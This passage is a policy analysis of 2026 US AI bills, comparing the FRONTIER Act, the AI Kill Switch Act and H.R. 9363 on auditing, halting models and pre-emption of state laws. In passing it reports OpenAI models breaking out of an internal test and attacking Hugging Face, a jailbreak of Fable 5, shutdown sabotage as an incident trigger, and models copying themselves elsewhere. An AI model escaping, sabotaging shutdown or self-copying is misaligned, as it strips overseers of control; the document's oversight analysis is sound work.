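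The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a private auditor, called an "independent verification organization", that the centre had certified, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The auditor would have full access to the company's records, staff and systems, and would check every six months whether the company was following its own safety plan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

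Some Republicans disliked the ban on state laws. Representative Chip Roy called federal pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group objected instead that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Seven weeks later the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. They had developed it as part of the same framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and referral to two House committees, both on 23 July.

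The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules and grant the licences.

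The verifier would check that a company follows its own plan and judge whether the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. This standard is flexible, since a very useful model could pass with a risk that would disqualify a less useful one. It is also hard to apply, because two competent verifiers could disagree about how large a speedup in drug discovery would justify a small chance of mass deaths.

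The verifier would report to the company and the under secretary at least twice a year, and the under secretary could order extra assessments. But the bill does not require the verifier to examine each model before release, so a company could launch one between reports. The government would not test models itself under this bill, which does not mention the federal testing centre.

### The power to halt a model

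The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The power would cover development and internal use as well as sales, so it would reach a company's American staff, which the June export controls could not.

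The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, after either giving the company a chance to fix the problem or explaining in writing why there was no time. That order would last at most 45 days. The company could request a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within 30 days of the request. To continue the restriction, the secretary would need to issue a final order based on a written finding that included its factual basis. The final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

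Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) proposed a different power in the AI Kill Switch Act. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that legislators were treating OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face as a reason for more regulation. Trahan told the publication that "Congress is struggling to keep up".

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models, cut off users and shut the whole system down. The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA's director, could order these steps after an incident, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or causing ten deaths. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days,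 the request would fail.

The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test, so the company could argue that the bill would not have covered the episode lawmakers were citing. Officials could reply that the test stopped being controlled when the models escaped. Limiting the exception to tests that affect no outsiders would be safer. A shutdown order would also do little to stop a model that had already copied itself to someone else's computers.

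| | H.R. 9363 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or assesses? | The federal testing centre | Licensed private verifiers | Nobody before release |
| Who can compel access? | Nobody | Verifiers, at the largest developers; Commerce can demand their full reports | Homeland Security, by subpoena or by inspection after an order |
| Who can halt a model? | Nobody | The commerce secretary | The secretary of homeland security, after an incident |
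| For how long? | No such power | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No stated limit |
| Court review | No orders to review | Federal district court in Washington, once the order is final | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days |
| Congress | Annual report | A copy of each order within three days, and reports twice a year | A report on each order, with no deadline |

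### The 2027 defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so members often attach bills to it that would not get a vote of their own. H.R. 9363 would amend an AI law that Congress passed as part of the 2021 defence act. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the 2027 act on 8 December.

The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, an earlier House text, has sections on deploying AI models rapidly and updating the Pentagon's policy for autonomous systems. The previous year's act required the Pentagon to set up a committee to prepare for advanced AI and provided for a framework for assessing models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Measures like these can make the Pentagon a better-informed customer. A customer can turn down a model that fails its tests, but it cannot demand to examine a model it isn't buying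 or keep that model from the public.

### Competing designs and the interests behind them

The bills combine ideas that people outside Congress had proposed separately. The FRONTIER Act comes close to the third-party testing and blocking power that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for, but its verifiers judge a company's precautions as a whole and need not test every model before release.

Under the drug-style approval that Kevin Hassett had suggested, a developer would have to persuade officials to let it release a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to justify stopping one. The Center for American Progress favours a temporary power to restrict models, with safeguards on its use. *The Next Mythos Moments*, an article in Lawfare, argues for investment in anticipating the next shock. H.R. 9363 contains a modest version of that idea, an annual report to Congress on dangerous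 capabilities that AI systems might plausibly gain in the coming years.

Supporters of licensed verifiers say the verifiers can keep up with the technology better than a statute can. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the FRONTIER Act for not writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, likes the idea that verifiers would compete and would lose their licences for poor work.

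Competition could also work against safety. The developer chooses and retains its verifier, so a strict verifier might lose business to a lenient one. The bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to the under secretary. It also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they commit wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence. The under secretary could remove much of this problem by assigning verifiers to companies, if Congress allowed it.

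The developers have their own interests in these proposals. Anthropic already lets outsiders test its models, so compulsory testing would be less of a burden for it than for a rival that does not. It would also benefit from clear limits on the power used to take Fable 5 offline. OpenAI is protecting its sales as well as defenders' access when it objects to government-approved customer lists.

Both companies would gain from replacing many state laws with one federal law. The FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules covers fewer subjects than the June draft's but has no end date. The ban targets laws like those in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Self-interest does not make the proposals wrong, but Congress should be wary of trading state laws for a federal system that may lack staff.

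### The Fable 5 episode under two of the bills

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force on 12 June 2026, and Fable 5 had used enough computing power to fall under it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to determine, at least provisionally, that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Amazon's jailbreak looks like weak evidence of such a risk.

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could write the same exploit code. The bill is inconsistent on this point. It counts help with a cyber weapon as a catastrophic risk only if the help "is not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But its exception for public information covers only what is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so officials could have replied that answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 did not count.

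Anthropic would at least have known what it had to do, because the order would have had to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the order, and any fix that would help, such as a new classifier. Congress would have received a copy by 15 June. Instead, House members were still asking Commerce on 18 June to explain its legal authority.

The restrictions might have lasted longer, though. A hearing decision could have come as late as 22 July, and the provisional order could have run until 27 July, whereas Commerce withdrew its controls on 30 June. The customer that sued on 23 June could have challenged a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds.

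Commerce might also have tried to avoid the new law. The emergency power would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter instead cited emerging technologies and foreign military intelligence. A court would have had to decide whether those were the real reasons.

H.R. 9363 would still have allowed Commerce to send the same letter, but it would have given the testing centre's director, Chris Fall, a right to join the White House's discussions. He could then have asked, before the shutdown, for time to compare Fable with weaker models. This would have helped only if officials had treated that day's hurried calls as a formal interagency process and had listened to him.

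### Objections and replies

Any power to halt a model could become a way to punish a company that the president dislikes, and the administration's feud with Anthropic makes this a realistic worry. Supporters can answer that officials already restrict models through export letters that they need not publish, and that a statute would add written reasons, deadlines and review by judges. That answer is good for final orders but weaker for the first 45 days, when the commerce secretary would issue the order, choose the hearing officer and decide the result. Making the hearing officer independent would require little change to the proposal and would improve it considerably.

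Some critics fear that a mandate would concentrate power in the security agencies and a few large companies. Order 14409 already lets the NSA director designate dangerous models using a secret score, so a law that gave the work to a civilian department would shift power away from the security agencies. The FRONTIER Act also places its heaviest duties on the richest developers and spares small ones. A shortage of verifiers may be the greater danger, because the under secretary would hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three firms could do the work. The bill would at least require Congress's auditors to report each year on the number of verifiers and their independence from the AI industry.

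Delay would matter most if models needed approval before release. If every review took 30 days, customers and the people defending hospitals and banks would get each new model a month later than they otherwise could. The lag would not grow as long as reviewers could handle several models at once. Allowing release when reviewers miss a deadline, as in the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, would limit the wait but let untested models through. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of the delay only because it doesn't require a check before each release.

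Testing also exposes a company's secrets to more people. The FRONTIER Act would let developers impose reasonable security rules on verifiers and require annual auditors to read documents on site without taking copies. Inspecting a model where it already runs is much safer than collecting the weights in a government database. H.R. 9363 protects secrets more strongly by letting the company control publication, but that control could keep hospitals and banks from learning about risks that affect them.

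No American law can recall weights that a Chinese company has published. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, which the under secretary could raise but not lower, would also exclude many open models, including R1. A law can still stop an American developer before it publishes dangerous weights, when an order is most useful, so opponents who conclude that restricting American models is pointless go too far. For foreign models, the government needs to test quickly and warn defenders early, which the duty to test in H.R. 9363 would help it do.

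The hardest objection to answer is that Congress may create duties without paying for them. The FRONTIER Act would give the new under secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules but authorises no money for the office, and the fees the office would charge developers may cover only the cost of registering them. Large developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the under secretary first licensed one able to take on a client. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and Commerce licensed the first such verifier that October, companies could wait until October 2028 to hire one, and the first regular report might not arrive until the spring of 2029.

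The AI Kill Switch Act would add to the work of CISA, which has recently lost staff. The agency would have 90 days to write binding rules on shutdown systems and would have to update them every year. It would also need enough experts to tell, within hours of an incident, whether a company had turned off its model.
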